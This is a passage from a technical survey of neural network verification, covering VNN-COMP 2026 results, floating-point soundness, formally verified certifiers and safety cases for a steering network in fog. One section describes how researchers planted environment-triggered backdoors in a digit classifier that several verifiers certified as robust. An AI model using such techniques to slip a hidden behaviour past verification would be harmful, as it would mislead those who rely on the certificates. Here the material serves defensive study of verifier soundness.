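The comparison with SuperSimple shows how much of the result comes from the linear bounds alone. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops. It computes bounds with the same software library as α,β-CROWN, but it proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Part of this difference comes from the choice of problems, since three benchmarks excluded cases that CROWN or a similar method could already prove. Without those three benchmarks, SuperSimple still proved 544 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,593.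 α,β-CROWN adds branch and bound, cutting planes and a GPU, so the remaining difference cannot be attributed to branching alone.

On some problems the additions hardly matter. SuperSimple settled 149 of the 150 instances in a malware-detection benchmark, more than either zonotope tool. Konstantin Kaulen, who developed SuperSimple, entered it partly to identify benchmarks that are now so easy that they no longer distinguish between modern tools.

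Tools with similar sets can also get very different scores. PyRAT and CORA both rely on zonotopes, but PyRAT scored 758 points more. About 80% of that difference comes from 11 benchmarks on which CORA did not compete or settled no instances. On the 13 benchmarks where CORA settled at least one instance, PyRAT scored 1,207 and CORA scored 1,056. The overall scores therefore reflect which networks each tool can handle more than how tight its zonotopes are.

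A tool's main aim can be to support different kinds of network. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) extends star sets to video, to networks that process graphs and to small errors in a network's weights, using the same definition of a star set throughout. The contest gives no credit for supporting a kind of network that none of its benchmarks contain.

The tools also ran on different hardware, and the three without a GPU finished 9th, 11th and 12th. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, explains that such comparisons are difficult because a verifier without a GPU can work on a separate problem on each processor core, whereas a GPU verifier uses the whole GPU for one problem. Comparing time per problem can therefore make the cheaper hardware look worse than it is.

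Speed within the time limit also doesn't affect the score. On the first 45 aircraft instances in the contest's log, PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds per instance, while nnenum took between 1.0 and 77.5 seconds. Both tools solved all 45 and earned the same points. nnenum's times may vary more because it can fall back on splitting star sets exactly, and the number of splits depends heavily on the network.

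Developers can tune their tools for the contest's benchmarks, but most users cannot. König instead ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers. Of 2,500 problems with handwritten digits, at least one of the three GPU verifiers solved 2,308, but only 948 were solved by all three. One weak tool could produce such a gap, so König also calculated how many fewer problems a group of verifiers would solve without each member. The leading tools complemented each other strongly, which a ranking by total score does not show.

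In the 2026 results, the tool ACT reported that it had proved all 200 properties on the vision transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT finished only tenth overall, though. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with a known counterexample, so the contest is unlikely to detect a mistaken proof there.

Most input sets in the contest are boxes, which suits methods that start from an interval for each input. On ℓ2 balls, β-CROWN proved far fewer properties than the ellipsoid-based methods. The new VNN-LIB 2.0 file format lets designers write more varied properties, including ones that involve several networks or several copies of one network. PyRAT's developers say it can handle these because its zonotopes track relations between inputs and networks. On one new benchmark built from the aircraft networks, α,β-CROWN proved 46 properties, PyRAT 40 and Vibecheck 34.

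The contest compares complete programs. On its mostly box-shaped problems, those that use linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU currently settle the most instances. Measuring the effect of a set's shape requires changing the sets while keeping everything else the same. Koller and colleagues did this by switching their zonotope refinement on and off in a single verifier, and the result varied across benchmarks.

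### One verdict for different guarantees

A property file in the contest describes the counterexamples to look for. A tool that has proved the property returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable) because no input fits the description. The contest uses the same label and gives the same 10 points when a tool has only failed to find a counterexample.

SobolBox returns "unsat" on this weaker basis. It spreads sample points over the input set, improves the most extreme ones by numerical optimisation, and checks whether the range of outputs it has found breaks the property. This range lies inside the reachable set rather than enclosing it, so the search could miss a narrow spike in the output, like the one at the corner $(1,1)$ in the previous section. The tool's developer, Sarthak Das, calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

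SobolBox, a sampling tool, often gives correct "unsat" verdicts. It gave that verdict for 115 properties of the aircraft networks, and other tools proved all 115. On two benchmarks it settled every instance and scored 100 points, the same as α,β-CROWN. In 2025 it gave 1,122 "unsat" verdicts, more than PyRAT's 1,074, although some of them were wrong. Counting every "unsat" verdict as a proof would have ranked SobolBox third that year.

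Conformal verification could mix the guarantees in the same way. According to *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, in NNV's documentation, results from the tool's conformal mode are guaranteed only "with high probability under a given distribution". Ladner and colleagues list a similar option for n2v.

It is unclear whether either tool used the option for any of its "unsat" verdicts. NNV's *VNN-COMP & ARCH-COMP* describes a strategy of testing 100 random samples for a counterexample and then running star-set reachability, with no conformal step. But the team chose a machine with a GPU, and the conformal method is the only part of NNV that uses one. The contest's tables give one "unsat" count per tool without separating the methods, so we can't tell from them whether NNV's 1,028 verdicts and n2v's 632 are all proofs.

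## Whether a "verified" result holds for the deployed program

A neural network is defined over real numbers, but a computer runs it in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after almost every operation. Most verifiers bound the outputs of the real-number network rather than those of the deployed program. For an ordinarily trained network, these outputs usually differ very little. But the difference depends on the precision, the hardware and the order of the additions, and someone who controls the weights can make it large enough to change every answer.

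### Rounding and the order of additions

Single precision keeps 24 binary digits. Just above $2^{24}$, about 16.8 million, neighbouring numbers are 2 apart, so $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$. The result of a sum can therefore depend on its order:

$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1.$$

Double precision keeps 53 digits, so both sums give 1 there, and the same problem appears at $2^{53}$.

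Users rarely choose the order of arithmetic operations. It depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the program processes together, and on parallel hardware it can change from run to run. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore distinguishes theoretical soundness, where a verifier correctly bounds the ideal network's outputs, from practical soundness, where its bounds cover every output the deployed program can give.

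In the running example, the ideal output $y$ is at most 1.5 for inputs in the square with $x_1 \le 0.5$. Suppose the program adds $2^{24}$ to $y$ and then subtracts it, which changes nothing in real arithmetic. In single precision, the input $(0.5, 1)$ gives $y = 1.5$, the addition rounds up to $2^{24} + 2$, and the program returns 2, violating the bound that holds for the ideal network.

### Outward rounding

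A verifier that uses intervals can allow for rounding by always rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. In the example, adding $2^{24}$ to the range $[0, 1.5]$ gives $[2^{24}, 2^{24} + 2]$, and subtracting it gives $[0, 2]$, which contains the program's output. But a verifier that cancels the two constants first gets $[0, 1.5]$ and reports "verified".

Szász and colleagues proved that this limit is general. Outward rounding covers the program's result if the verifier uses the program's precision and adds in the same order, but it may not if the orders differ. For example, take the sum of 1, 1 and $\omega$, where $\omega$ is the point at which neighbouring floating-point numbers become 2 apart. A verifier that computes $(1 + 1) + \omega$ does not round, so its interval is the single number $\omega + 2$. A program that computes $(\omega + 1) + 1$ rounds away each 1 and returns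 $\omega$, which is outside that interval.

The same example works for linear bounds such as CROWN's, because bounding a sum of constants reduces to interval arithmetic. Zonotope tools need more than outward rounding, since their generators contain rounded numbers too. DeepZ turns each coefficient into a small interval and, at every addition, adds an error term proportional to the size of the numbers. This lets the verifier run in higher precision than the program, but it doesn't cover every order of addition. With nine 1s in the example instead of two, the program's result again falls outside the bound.

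Not every tool accounts for rounding errors. PyRAT's developers state that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU, but the α,β-CROWN version that Szász and colleagues tested ignored rounding errors in its linear bounds.

Trying every order would take too long, and sorting the numbers does not reliably find the worst one. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard. However, a verifier only needs to enclose the worst result. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses a standard bound that holds for any order. For a weighted sum of $n$ terms, the rounding error is at most

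$$\big((1+u)^n - 1\big) \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i z_i|,$$

plus a tiny amount for numbers close to zero. Here $u$ is $2^{-24}$ in single precision and $2^{-11}$ in half precision. With 3,072 inputs, the factor in front of the sum is about 0.02% in single precision but about 3.5 in half precision, where the bound is useless.

### Networks that behave differently on different machines

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues added a backdoor to a robustly trained digit classifier. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, and here the trigger is the computing environment rather than the image. One added neuron always receives the input 1, so its output is the sum of its weights and bias. Depending on how the program rounds that sum, the rest of the backdoor either does nothing or shifts the class scores by one position. Accuracy is 98.11% when it does nothing and 0.11% when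 it shifts the scores.

The experiments covered three order-dependent networks in eight environments, one for each combination of two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. They also included a network that depends on precision. The last column covers eight verifiers.

| Network | Sum in the added neuron | Exact value | Value that triggers the backdoor | Environments that triggered it | Verifiers that missed it |
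|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | $\omega + 1 - \omega$ | 1 | 0 | single precision | 8 |
| Order1 | 15 rounds of $+\omega$, $+1$, $-\omega$, with each $\omega$ in four parts | 15 | anything except 0 | 5 of 8 | 0 |
| Order2 | 512 terms of $1/256$, then $+\omega - \omega$ | 2 | 0 | 1 of 8 | 4 |
| Order3 | 512 terms of 1, then $+\omega - \omega$ | 512 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 8 |

Small changes in the environment greatly changed accuracy. With PyTorch on a GPU, Order1's accuracy was 0.11% on single images and 98.11% on batches of ten.

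The verifiers were MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. When they missed a backdoor, they typically reported that 94 to 97 of the 100 test images were robust. All of them caught Order1, but its exact sum triggers the backdoor, so any theoretically sound verifier should catch it. For the single-precision version of β-CROWN, the precision test used a reversed network in which the exact value triggers the backdoor. β-CROWN still verified this network, so in that configuration its result was wrong for the ideal network too.

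Murray's bound would have exposed Order3. It allows an error of about 1,030 around the exact value of 512, and that range includes 0.

These backdoors need enormous weights, so anyone who inspects the network would probably notice them. Szász and colleagues say their purpose was theoretical, though they suggest an attacker could spread the weights over several layers. None of the tested environments triggered Order3. The study shows that a "verified" verdict gives little protection against a malicious supplier, but not that rounding often breaks ordinary networks.

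### Formally verified certifiers

A verifier's code can also be wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examined an earlier tool based on Lipschitz constants. Such a tool computes a limit $L$ on how fast the margin between two class scores can change. It certifies an ℓ2 radius $\epsilon$ if the top score leads every other score by more than $L\epsilon$.

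Tobler and colleagues found three faults in the tool. The most serious affected networks with small weights. When the researchers repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, the network's behaviour stayed essentially the same, but the tool computed far too small a value of $L$. It reported that 98.42% of test digits were correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58, but the researchers found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. The tool also certified any output whose scores were all equal, and rounding could reduce $L$ to zero.

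Their replacement is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that proves code meets its specification. It uses exact fractions and approaches $L$ from above, so it can't underestimate $L$. If this program certifies an output, no input within the radius changes the ideal network's answer. The proof covers the certifier's code, but not the rounding in the network itself.

For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray then found inputs that the verified certifier accepted even though the single-precision program changed its answer within the certified radius. But those radii were at most about 0.000002, and a search over test images found no such case at the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3.

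He then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusting the output layer to cancel the addition. The Lipschitz constants stayed the same and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but the rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates. Similar changes to a clothing classifier and a CIFAR-10 classifier produced 204 and 370 false certificates, respectively.

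Murray's own certifier requires a larger margin:

$$\hat m(x) - L\epsilon - \big(E_{\text{centre}} + E_{\text{ball}}\big) > 0.$$

Here $\hat m(x)$ is the margin between the program's scores at $x$. $E_{\text{centre}}$ bounds the rounding error in that margin, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ bounds the rounding error in the margin at every other input in the ball. The check needs both bounds because $L$ applies only to the ideal network, so we have to convert the program's margin to the ideal network's at $x$, then convert back at the other input.

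If the check succeeds and a separate check shows that no number grows too large for the program's number format, the program gives the same class for every input in the ball that the format can represent. The theorem covers fully connected networks with activations such as ReLU that add no rounding of their own. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the certifier he ran is an unverified Python program. Tobler and colleagues did verify their code, but for an ideal network without rounding.

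The new check rejected every certificate that the search had refuted. It reduced verified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where the loss was larger, but comparing the program with a double-precision run before deployment recovered most of it.

### Whether loose bounds absorb rounding error

A tighter enclosure leaves less room for rounding error. Murray explains that a certificate can fail only if the rounding errors exceed the margin by which the check passes plus the conservatism of the bound. A complete verifier has no conservatism, so it can prove a property that holds by less than the program's rounding error.

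A loose bound does not reliably protect against rounding error. Lipschitz bounds are very conservative, yet the altered classifiers still produced false certificates, because rounding error can grow while the conservatism stays the same.

The Order2 results also depend on more than shape. DeepPoly and β-CROWN both use linear bounds, but DeepPoly caught the backdoor and β-CROWN missed it. All four verifiers that caught it belong to the ERAN toolkit, which widens its intervals to allow for rounding. Szász and colleagues think that this widening, or a different order of additions, covered the triggering value by luck.

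Allowing for rounding can also make a bound too loose to use. On most of the models that Murray tested in single precision, ERAN's GPUPoly lost most of its certificates because of its rounding allowance. How carefully a tool bounds rounding error can therefore matter more than the shape of its sets.

### Counterexamples and wrong results in the contest

A counterexample is evidence about a program that someone has run. In VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues checked each counterexample with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. Earlier contests had allowed a small tolerance on the input limits, which enlarged the input set. A property could then be true on the original set and false on the enlarged one, so opposite verdicts could both count as correct.

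The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on a counterexample's input. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrules any claimed proof. If the output is only within $10^{-4}$ of a violation, the counterexample goes into a separate class that earns full points but cannot be used against other tools. The reference program also rounds, so near a boundary a tool could still, in principle, lose points for a correct proof about the ideal network.

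The contest also counts missing counterexamples as wrong results. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10 and SobolBox 2, while CORA and α,β-CROWN had one each. The other five tools had none.

We can learn little about Agate's proofs from its total. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. This fits the results on the sentence benchmark safeNLP, where Agate received 661 penalties and other tools found valid counterexamples for 662 instances, so most of its "falsified" verdicts were probably right.

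A false proof is harder to detect, so some benchmarks use problems whose answers their designers already know. SAT ReLU encodes 100 logical formulas as networks. The 50 satisfiable formulas give networks with a counterexample, and the other 50 give networks without one. Four tools answered all 100 correctly, while SuperSimple received 14 penalties and CORA received one. SoundnessBench uses hidden counterexamples for the same purpose. NeuralSAT received eight penalties there, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty. These tests can expose a faulty verifier, but passing them does not show that a tool handles other kinds of network correctly.

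### Checking the proof instead of the verifier

Numerical solvers introduce another source of error in the verifiers that rely on them. A linear programming solver stops when its answer is within some tolerance, so the maximum it returns may be slightly too low. It also returns a dual solution, the multipliers of the dual problem. If none of these multipliers is negative, a checker can use them to compute a valid bound in exact or outward-rounded arithmetic, without relying on the solver's maximum.

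Semidefinite programs need a similar check. The identity that proved $y \le 2$ on the disc had exact coefficients, but a solver returns rounded ones. The remainder may then no longer be a sum of squares, because rounding can give its matrix a slightly negative eigenvalue. The checker has to bound how far the remainder can fall below zero and loosen the bound on $y$ by that amount.

Attackers can exploit these errors. A 2021 attack used specially built networks to cause numerical errors inside the verifier. It still defeated MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly in tests by Szász and colleagues.

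Some verifiers now produce a proof that a separate program can check. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) describes how this works for Marabou. The proof contains the tree of splits and, for each final case, multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution.

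Take the proof of $y \le 2.5$ by neuron splits. In the case $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, the first neuron is off, and the constraints include

$$y \le 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 1, \qquad x_1 \le 1, \qquad -x_2 \le 1.$$

Multiplying the three constraints by 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and adding the results gives $y \le 2$, which contradicts the assumption that $y > 2.5$. A checker only has to do this kind of arithmetic for each case and confirm that the cases cover every possibility.

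The first proof checker for Marabou was an unverified C++ program. Researchers later wrote one in Imandra, a theorem prover with exact arithmetic, and proved the checker correct. The contest's organisers hope eventually to require proofs for "verified" verdicts. Such a proof would rule out mistakes by the verifier, but it would still apply only to the ideal network, which uses exact arithmetic. For example, the robustness properties that the verifiers proved for Order3 can be true in exact arithmetic, and a correct checker would then accept valid proofs of them. The program could still misclassify almost every image on a machine that adds the numbers in another order.

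## From a verified property to evidence in a safety case

A verifier checks one property of one network. Someone deciding whether to put that network in a car needs to know something broader, such as whether the car will stay in its lane. A safety case is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The verifier's proof can be part of this argument, but the argument also depends on premises that no verifier checks.

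### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts the contents of safety cases into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car stays in its lane in fog". Evidence is a result that others can check, such as a test log or a proof. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

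Engineers usually break a broad claim into narrower ones until they have direct evidence for each. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) shows a standard example in which the top claim is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. This claim rests on the claim that engineers have dealt with every hazard they identified, which in turn rests on a separate claim about each hazard. The example also records the assumption that the list of hazards is complete. If the list is incomplete, the top claim can be false even when all the evidence is correct.

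Lee and colleagues say that a formal proof needs a sound method and a qualified tool, and should cover the critical properties. The verified model must match the system engineers built, and a reader must be able to trace the assumptions. Formal proofs are still fairly rare in this literature, and roughly three times as many of the reviewed studies use empirical tests.

### A steering network in fog

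In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) applied a verifier to networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. For each of two roads, a highway and an arterial road with tighter curves, they trained one network only on clear conditions and another on a mix of clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons. They control only the steering, and a separate controller holds the speed at 20 mph.

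The input set starts from two images taken at the same camera position, one in clear weather and one in fog. It contains every blend of the two:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{fog}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

This is a line segment, which is a zonotope with a single generator. The researchers cut each segment into 16 pieces and used CROWN to bound how far the steering could move from its clear-weather value.

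They then needed a limit on the steering error. The car has 0.668 metres (2.19 feet) of room on either side. At speed $v$ and with wheelbase $L$, a constant steering error $\Delta$ that lasts for time $T$ moves the car sideways by about

$$\frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\,\Delta.$$

With $T = 1.85$ seconds, a steering error of 0.84 degrees leaves no room. The verifier certifies a network if its steering error, averaged over all camera positions on a lap, stays below 0.84 degrees for every choice of fog strength at every position. Ghalan and colleagues also drove each network three times in each condition.

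| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | stayed in lane, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Highway, mixed | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial, clear only | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, mixed | stayed in lane, not certified | stayed in lane, not certified | stayed in lane, certified |

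The certificates agree with the drives in 10 of the 12 cases, and no certified network left its lane. The highway results are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers chose $T$ based on when cars left the lane on that road. They reused that value on the arterial, where the certificates and drives agree in four of the six cases.

Going from "certified" to "safe enough to drive in fog" takes at least four premises:

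1. The input set contains the disturbances the car will meet.
2. The checked positions represent the roads and conditions it will drive in.
3. The output property excludes the hazard.
4. The verdict holds for the program that runs in the car.

If the evidence is a conformal set, the argument also requires that operating conditions resemble those during calibration and that the remaining failure rate is tolerable.

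### Whether the input set contains real disturbances

The segment contains the clear image and the foggy one, but thinner fog may not lie on it. In a standard model of fog, light from an object keeps a fraction $t$ of its strength on the way to the camera, and the fog's own brightness replaces the rest. Halving the density of the fog changes this fraction to $\sqrt t$. To match the thinner fog, a pixel needs the blend strength

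$$s = \frac{1-\sqrt t}{1-t} = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt t}.$$

A nearby patch of road with $t = 0.81$ needs $s \approx 0.53$, while a distant patch with $t = 0.04$ needs $s \approx 0.83$. No single strength fits both, so a proof for the segment doesn't cover this image.

Ghalan and colleagues object that a norm ball large enough to include a night-time image also includes images no camera could produce. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, similarly complains that research on attacks often stays within norm balls, while real changes come from rain, fog or someone altering the scene.

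A set between these extremes may work better. An engineer could render fog at several densities, measure how far each image lies from the segment, and add a small box of that size around the segment. The result is a zonotope with one long generator for the fog and a short one for each pixel. It is harder to verify than the segment but much smaller than a ball that reaches the foggy image.

Realistic-looking images are not enough, though. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a fog formula that reproduced the simulator's images fairly well ($R^2 = 0.848$), but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. They left out rain because the simulator draws it with a random element that two images can't capture.

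The set can also be too large. Each of the 133 camera positions on the arterial has its own fog strength, so the set is a 133-dimensional box. It includes patterns in which the fog changes to its most harmful strength every 1.6 seconds, which real fog doesn't do. The mixed-trained network stays within the limit when all positions have the same fog strength, but reaches 1.18 times the limit when each position gets its own worst value. It therefore fails the property as stated, even though it drove safely in fog. Limiting how much the strength can change between neighbouring positions would turn the box into a polytope that excludes such patterns.

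### Whether the checked points represent the operating domain

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is meant to operate in. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, derive this domain from hazards. For a self-parking car, they start with a collision with a pedestrian and trace possible causes, such as a missed detection or late braking. They then list the conditions that affect each cause, including fog, lighting, speed and the road surface, and give each condition a measurable range. For example, they divide fog into five bands of visibility, from above 1,610 metres to below 60 metres.

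A proof at 133 positions on one lap covers very little of such a domain. A change of road can also change the result. The clear-trained network for the highway was certified in fog, but the one for the arterial left the lane. Ghalan and colleagues ruled out network size and image resolution as explanations, and think the cause is the arterial itself, whose tightest curves have about half the radius of the highway's.

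Sampling can fill part of the gap. If an engineer draws 59 positions at random from the whole domain and the verifier proves the property at all of them, the engineer can be 95% confident that the verifier would succeed on at least 95% of positions in the domain. This reasoning doesn't apply to successive positions on one lap, because they are not a random sample of roads.

The shape of the input set determines whether sampling is necessary. When the inputs are a few physical quantities, such as position and speed, boxes can cover the whole domain without gaps. Balls around photographs can't do this, because a new photograph almost always falls outside all of them. A verifier could instead check each image as it arrives, if it can compute bounds fast enough. That would show the network's answer is stable around the image, but not that the answer is correct, because nobody has labelled the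 new image.

Conditions can also move outside the domain while the system is running. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance therefore measure the environment during operation and update a confidence score for the object detector. The same kind of monitor could support a proof by handing over control when the measured conditions leave the proven range. The safety case would then need evidence that the monitor works.

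### Whether the output property excludes the hazard

In the steering study, the hazard is that the car leaves its lane, but the property limits the average steering error over the whole lap. If the error is ten times the limit at five consecutive positions and zero at the other 128, the average is 0.38 of the limit, so the verifier would certify the network. But the error lasts more than six seconds, easily long enough for the car to leave its lane.

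The experiments show signs of this problem. On the arterial, the clear-trained network left its lane on every lap in full-strength fog and full-strength low sun, although its average error in those conditions was only 0.69 and 0.37 of the limit, respectively. Ghalan and colleagues point out that the error is larger at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 in 41% fog and 1.87 in 60% low sun, and that a check at full strength alone would have missed this larger error. That is a good reason to verify the whole range, but it doesn't explain why the car failed at full strength, and nobody drove it at intermediate strengths. Probably either the average misses errors that matter, or the car drifted to positions from which the researchers had no images.

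The property also measures the change from clear-weather steering, which is itself imperfect. On a clear day, the mixed-trained arterial network came within 0.89 feet of the edge of its allowance, yet the limit allows the full 2.19 feet for the disturbance alone. In low sun, where the verifier certified this network, the car used the entire allowance, to two decimal places.

Ghalan and colleagues tried a stricter property, based on the single worst image, but networks that drove well failed it. An average over every two-second stretch of road would match the hazard more closely, but it would require more camera positions, since the current ones are 1.6 seconds apart. The closed-loop methods described earlier could bound the car's position directly, but the controllers in this year's contest had at most 12 inputs, far fewer than a camera image has.

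Most verifiers need an output property with flat sides, while a hazard can have a curved boundary. An engineer can replace the safe set with a polytope inside it. A proof that the network's outputs stay inside the polytope still rules out the hazard, but it may be harder to find because some safe outputs now count as violations.

### Whether the verdict holds for the deployed program

Rounding can make a program behave differently from the ideal network, whatever shape of enclosure the verifier uses. An assessor can deal with this by requiring bounds that include rounding error and checking that the deployed weights are the verified ones.

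Updates are a more common problem. A proof applies to one set of weights, so it lapses when a developer retrains the network. Lee and colleagues note that many AI products depend on another company's model, which may change without the product's owner knowing. Yan and colleagues describe how evidence goes out of date when nobody reruns the verification. Their system turns structured requirements into formal statements, runs the verification tools and puts the results into the safety case automatically. They applied it to models of robot control software, but it would also be useful for neural networks.

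Doubt about any premise adds to doubt about the conclusion. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of the four premises. Without assuming anything about how errors in the premises are related, the assessor can justify only 80% confidence in the conclusion. A tighter enclosure or a formally verified checker would raise this figure only if it made one of the premises more certain.

### Whether the remaining failure rate is tolerable

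A miss rate of $10^{-4}$ sounds small, but a system that processes a million inputs a day can then have 100 misses daily. Demonstrating a lower rate takes many samples. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 99% confidence that the rate is below $p$, this chance must be at most 1%, which gives

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 100}{p} \approx \frac{4.6}{p}.$$

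| Failure rate to rule out | Failures per day at a million inputs | Failure-free samples needed | Time to collect them at a million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 10,000 | 459 | under a minute |
| $10^{-4}$ | 100 | 46,000 | about an hour |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1 | 4.6 million | 4.6 days |
| $10^{-9}$ | 1 every 1,000 days | 4.6 billion | 12.6 years |

A single failure in the last row raises the requirement to about 6.6 billion samples. Video frames are also not independent, since a network that fails on one frame will probably fail on the next. Road testing has the same difficulty. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate that showing an improvement over a road with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres would take 6.62 billion test kilometres.

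A miss doesn't always cause harm. If another safeguard catches 99% of misses, only one of the 100 daily misses goes uncaught. But the safety case needs evidence that the safeguard doesn't fail in the same conditions as the network. Fog, for example, could obscure the view of both a camera and its backup.

The conformal guarantee also assumes that conditions in operation resemble those during calibration. The earlier experiments showed that a well-chosen score and shape can compensate for some changes in conditions, but not for a source of error that was absent from the calibration data.

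A worst-case proof covers every input in its set, so it needs no sampling there. An engineer must still show that real inputs fall inside the set. If the only evidence is a sample of past inputs, showing that fewer than one in a billion fall outside takes the same 4.6 billion samples. Physical limits can remove the need for sampling. For example, if a valve cannot open beyond 90 degrees, a working sensor will never report a larger angle to the network.

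### The claim that each kind of set supports

The wording of the claim depends on the input set and on whether the result comes from a proof or from samples, but not on the shape of the enclosure.

| Set | Claim |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ box as the input set | No change of up to $\epsilon$ in each input value, in any combination, makes the output unacceptable. |
| ℓ2 ball as the input set | No change with total ℓ2 length up to $\epsilon$ makes the output unacceptable. |
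| Segment between two images | No blend of these two images makes the output unacceptable. |
| Box, zonotope, polytope or ellipsoid as an enclosure | Every input in the stated input set gives an acceptable output. |
| Union of star sets from exact propagation | These are exactly the outputs that the input set can produce. |
| Enclosures of a feedback loop | From every state in the initial set, the modelled system avoids the unsafe states for the stated time. |
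| Ball from randomised smoothing | With 99.9% confidence, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer throughout this ball. |
| Conformal set with a two-level guarantee | With the stated confidence, at least 95% of new results from the calibration conditions fall inside this set. |
| Safe and unsafe boxes with known probabilities | If the inputs follow this distribution, the property holds with a probability between these two numbers. |

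The claims in all but the last three rows apply to the ideal network, unless the verifier also bounds rounding error. None of the claims establishes that the system is safe without the rest of the argument.

### What an "unknown" verdict contributes

An "unknown" verdict is not evidence of either safety or danger, and more computation sometimes resolves it. In the steering study, splitting each segment into four pieces instead of 16 gave one bound of 1.07 times the limit. Finer splitting may remove an excess this small.

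Unknown verdicts still have to be counted in the totals. For the standard CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, leaving out the unresolved images would raise verified accuracy from 66.04% to 70.7% without any new proofs. The remaining images would also probably be unrepresentative, because inputs near a decision boundary are harder to verify.

The verdicts can also show which input regions need more work. An engineer can try a tighter shape or a complete verifier on those regions, test them more heavily, or retrain the network there. If a region remains unresolved, the safety case can exclude it from the operating domain or require the system to hand over control on entering it. A search that finds no counterexample can go into the safety case as a test result, with a description of the search, but not as a proof.

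### What standards and regulators require

AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, guides developers through building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Developers start from the hazards of the whole system, derive safety requirements for the component, and then justify the data, training, verification and deployment. Testing and formal verification are both options for the verification stage, but a proof of robustness at some radius counts as evidence only if a safety requirement calls for it. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a narrower international standard from 2023, covers how to choose, apply and manage formal methods for proving that neural networks are robust.

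The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied how such proofs could help certify aircraft equipment. With the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, it applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, from April 2023, concludes that formal methods can help show stability, robustness and intended behaviour, which are among the objectives in the agency's machine learning guidance. The report recommends no specific tool and says the methods need to scale better to high-dimensional models. The bearing estimates inform maintenance on the ground, so an error in them is less immediately dangerous than one in a flight control.

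In 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. The specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work alongside them, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Reinforcement learning and generative AI will come later. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards such requirements.

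In a 2026 paper for civil aviation authorities, EASA says a developer has to show that the system performs its intended function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". The evidence EASA expects includes robustness tests, data quality controls, performance monitoring and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. A proof over a set of inputs can contribute to the robustness evidence, but the developer still has to explain how that set relates to the declared domain and how the proven property relates to a hazard.

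Car standards raise a similar difficulty. ISO 26262 covers components that malfunction, and works best when engineers can list the ways each one can fail. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a camera network misreading a foggy road. Both standards assume that engineers can list the relevant cases, which Ghalan and colleagues argue is a poor fit for networks that map images directly to steering. They present their certificates as one part of a safety case, and add that "certified" doesn't mean a regulator has approved the car.

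### Verifying parts of a language model

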